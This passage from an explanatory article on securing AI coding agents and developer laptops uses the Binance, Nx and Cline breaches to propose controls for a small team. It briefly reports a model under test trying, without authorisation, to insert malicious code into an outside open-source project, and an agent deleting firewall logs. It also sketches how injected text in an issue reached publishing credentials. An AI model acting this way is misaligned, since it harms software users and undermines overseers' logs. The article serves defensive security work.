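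Binance also has not named the coding tool that the operations engineer wanted in June. Nothing suggests that the tool was at fault, and the attackers only exploited the demand for it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the use of Binance's own AI tool. The other steps didn't require an AI model. They relied on a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

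Segal is right about those steps, which make the Binance case a much better example of what a developer's computer can expose than of what coding agents add to the risk. The AI tool still belongs in the assessment, because any tool that can help someone with access to one engineer's laptop take over a wallet engineer's laptop needs as much protection as the wallets.

### A design for a team of five

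Suppose that five people maintain the date formatter and also run a paid booking website. Two actions could do serious harm to others: publishing a new version of the package, and changing the live website, which holds customers' data. The team might set up these controls:

| Control | What the team sets up | Attack step it could have interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable workspaces | A fresh virtual machine for each task, which holds one project and disappears afterwards | Binance, September: the assignment infected a company computer |
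| Separate agent identities | An account for each agent that can read one repository and propose changes | Nx: malware uploaded stolen secrets through the victim's own GitHub account |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Tokens that work for one job and expire within an hour | Binance, October: attackers deployed a container nine days after finding the token |
| No publishing rights near untrusted content | A release pipeline that shares no cache, folder or credentials with agents that read outsiders' text | Cline: an issue title led to the publishing credentials |
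| Approved add-ons | A catalogue of tools, extensions and tool servers, with other installations blocked | Binance, June: an engineer installed the tampered Homebrew |
| Protected logs | Records of account and agent activity that neither developers nor agents can delete | Binance, 20 October: attackers took over two more computers |
| A recovery plan | Written steps for cutting off access and rebuilding machines, including agent settings | Miasma: the worm returned after users reinstalled Claude Code |

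Segal says that a disposable virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, "costs nothing and removes the entire attack". For a fake job assignment, that is true only if the engineer runs the assignment inside the virtual machine and the machine cannot reach company accounts. The team can encourage engineers to do this by giving everyone a disposable machine for unfamiliar code, without requiring a reason. It can also preinstall the coding agent in every workspace so that nobody has to search the web for an installer.

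The workspaces should contain the agent's credentials, not the developer's. In the Nx attack, malware found the developer's GitHub token on the same machine as the agent, so giving the agent a separate account would have achieved little while the token stayed on that machine. The agent's account can push to its own branches and open pull requests, but only a person can merge them, create repositories, or change workflows and settings files.

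Each agent also needs its own key so that the team can tell from the logs which agent did what, and can revoke one agent's key without stopping the others. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with five foreign government partners, warns about keys that never change or that several agents share. It also describes a weakness that separate identities don't fix. When an attacker manipulates a trusted agent, the resulting actions appear in the logs under the agent's real name and look legitimate.

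Limits on an agent's account are useful even without an outside attacker. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model it was testing had tried, without authorisation, to insert malicious code into an external open-source project.

### Credentials and approvals on a compromised laptop

If the token the attackers found on 20 October had lasted only an hour, it would have been useless on 29 October. But they still controlled the computer, so they could have waited for the operations engineer to request a new token and copied that. Short lifetimes work best against thieves who have a copy of a credential but no access to the machine. They also protect a team from its own mistakes. When Cline deleted the wrong npm token, the exposed one would have expired by itself if it had lasted only an hour.

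The team can better protect its most powerful credentials by keeping them off laptops. The release pipeline receives a publishing credential only when it runs, which requires approval from two people.

Two-person approval might not have saved Binance. By 20 October, the attackers controlled the computers of two people on the wallet side, and if approval takes only a click on a laptop, malware may be able to make that click. The second person in the team of five should therefore approve releases on a separate device that shows the version and the exact commit. A physical security key is cheaper, but the person pressing it sees only what the infected laptop displays and may approve the wrong release.

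The approved catalogue has a different gap. It lists trusted names, so it would not have blocked the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, but a one-day delay on new versions would have.

### Watching five laptops without a security team

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, suggests watching developers' machines for new SSH keys, programs newly set to run at startup, unusual access to credential files, and editors that open network tunnels. It also recommends combining these signals with records from repositories and cloud accounts. A strange process on a laptop is more suspicious if the same person's account then copies dozens of repositories.

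Nobody on a team of five has time to read such logs every day. A short list of alerts is more realistic: a release outside the normal pipeline, a new SSH key, a new access token, a change to a workflow, or an agent's account being used from an unknown machine. Some alerts should also trigger an automatic response, such as suspending the account that set them off. Datadog's alert came within seconds, but the attacker still had time to try again. With automatic suspension, the team loses a few minutes to each false alarm but doesn't depend on someone being awake to respond.

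The agent must not be able to delete its own records. In an example from the joint government guidance, someone asks an agent to install security patches and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

### Recovery has to include the agent

Binance's June response was competent by ordinary standards. The company found the malware, replaced the computer and reset the credentials. But the attackers still knew who worked on the wallets, and four months later they were back on the same engineer's computer, where they found a powerful token. After an incident like this, a team should assume that attackers will target the people whose names leaked, and should move sensitive permissions off those people's machines first.

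The October response had another problem. Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft was under way, as The Korea Times reports, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. The team of five can write its own procedure in an afternoon and practise it:

1. Disconnect the affected machine and stop any malware on it. Revoking a token first can trigger a wiper in some worms, such as Hades.
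2. From a clean computer, revoke the credentials and end the logged-in sessions that the machine could reach. Suspend the agents' accounts and pause releases.
3. Wipe the machine instead of just removing a bad extension or reinstalling the agent.
4. Rebuild the agent's settings from a reviewed copy. A backup of the home folder may restore a malicious hook or tool server along with everything else.
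5. Search every repository the machine could change for new hooks, instruction files and workflow edits, and check recent releases.

The fifth step can take much longer than the others because a developer with access to 40 repositories could have spread a worm to all of them. Restricting each agent to one repository therefore also shortens recovery.

### Which controls to set up first

Disposable workspaces and approved add-ons reduce the number of successful break-ins, but one person's bad decision can still let an attacker in. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, describes the attack as a campaign against hundreds of employees and systems in which only a few gave way. Suppose attackers approach 200 employees and each employee has a 1% chance of being deceived, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is deceived is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Training that halved each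 person's risk would still leave that chance at about 63%.

Limits on credentials and publishing rights still apply after somebody has made the mistake. The best first step for the team of five is therefore to remove publishing credentials from laptops and from any pipeline that reads strangers' text. This takes little work and protects both the team and the people who install the package. Separate agent accounts can come next. Workspaces take more effort to maintain, and logs have limited use until somebody has decided how to respond to alerts.

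### What governments advise and what they require

The most relevant official document is the joint guidance from CISA and the NSA in the United States and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Organisations are not legally required to follow it.

The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out running an agent with all of a developer's permissions, as many people do. But a task's risk depends partly on where the agent does it. Fixing a bug is low-risk in a workspace without credentials if someone reviews the change, but much riskier on a laptop that can deploy to a live system.

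The guidance warns against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had a similar flaw, since they continued to trust a folder after its settings had changed. The guidance also tells organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. For routine dependency updates, a bot with fixed rules may be enough.

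The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks and don't ask for a separate AI security programme. This suits development environments well because most of the controls in the team's design are older than coding agents. The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has recommended since 2022 that organisations separate their development environments and harden developers' computers. That framework is also voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

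The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is law. Under its main requirements, which take effect in December 2027, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU will have to meet security standards, take care over the outside components they use, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. The duty to report actively exploited flaws began in September 2026. But the act regulates products and contains no specific rules for coding agents, so a company could probably comply even if its developers' agents shared one permanent key.

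### Money and time

The design takes developers' time even when the software is free. If a developer waits one minute for each fresh workspace, and each of the five people starts ten a day for 230 days a year, the team loses about 190 hours a year, which would cost $19,000 at $100 an hour. If a serious compromise would cost the team $500,000, the workspaces pay for themselves only if they reduce the yearly chance of one by at least 3.8 percentage points. Nobody has measured that reduction, and a small team could reasonably doubt that it is that large.

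However, this calculation leaves out other people's losses. If an attacker publishes a malicious date formatter, most of the damage falls on the companies and customers who use it, so a team that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. Binance, which promised to cover its users' losses, is unusual in bearing so much of the cost itself. The investor Agnes Aistleitner expects financial firms to pass some of the cost of safer transfers on to customers as well, according to The Standard's *AI could increase cyber-heists across the globe, experts warn firms*.

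The loss of speed is easier to limit. An agent in a disposable workspace with no valuable credentials can run most commands without asking, so developers may regain some of the time they spend waiting for workspaces. Teams can then reserve slow checks for rare actions. Aistleitner suggests extra verification for large transfers, and a software release is comparable. A team may run thousands of commands for each version it publishes, so a ten-minute approval hardly affects its output. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, as Thoughtworks also recommends, but it should still require a second person.

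Some work will remain slower. A developer investigating a failure on the live website may need real data and real access, and an agent without them can't help much. The joint guidance accepts this sort of loss and, in advice highlighted by TinyFish, which builds AI agents, recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

### Maintainers who work alone

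Many packages have a single maintainer who works on them in the evenings for no pay. That person can't arrange for a second approver or watch for alerts, and has little reason to spend a weekend building workspaces to benefit companies that have never paid for the software.

A few measures are still realistic. Trusted Publishing replaces the stored npm token at no charge, and one line of configuration keeps GitHub's token out of the repository that an automated reviewer downloads. The maintainer can also sort strangers' issues by hand instead of running an agent on them. This adds little work for a project with three issues a week, but much more for a popular project with hundreds of issues, which is the kind attackers would most like to control.

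The companies that depend on these packages are better able to take on this burden. The bank can delay new versions, run its own builds in isolation and pay for a second maintainer. Registries and code hosts can reach even more people by making the safe setting the default, which requires no work from volunteers. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly places most of its duties on commercial manufacturers and exempts open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

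### Developers who work around the rules

The operations engineer clicked on an advertisement instead of using Binance's approved way to get software, according to Roberts (2026), in *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer*. The company also barred employees in non-public roles from having LinkedIn profiles, but the attackers found the job-seeking engineer on a job site through a profile that mentioned Binance. A spokesperson would not tell Roberts whether the engineer had broken the LinkedIn rule.

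Stricter rules could make this worse. If approval for a new coding tool takes three weeks, some developers will install it on a personal laptop, where the company has no logs and no control over the credentials they copy to it. Many Claude Code sessions already run without permission checks, which suggests that people readily give up protection for convenience. The approved route has to be nearly as quick as the unofficial one. The team of five could promise to review any requested tool within a day and provide a workspace without credentials where people can try it in the meantime.

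For the few actions that matter most, technical enforcement is more dependable than a rule. A developer can ignore a rule against publishing from a laptop, but a registry that accepts releases only from the pipeline will reject the attempt.

Segal also notes that an employee who suspects that a fake job interview assignment was malicious has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to using a company computer to interview elsewhere. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He proposes that employers announce in advance that they won't punish anyone who reports such a mistake. A company could also let employees exchange a laptop for a clean one without giving a reason, although this helps only if the employee suspects something.
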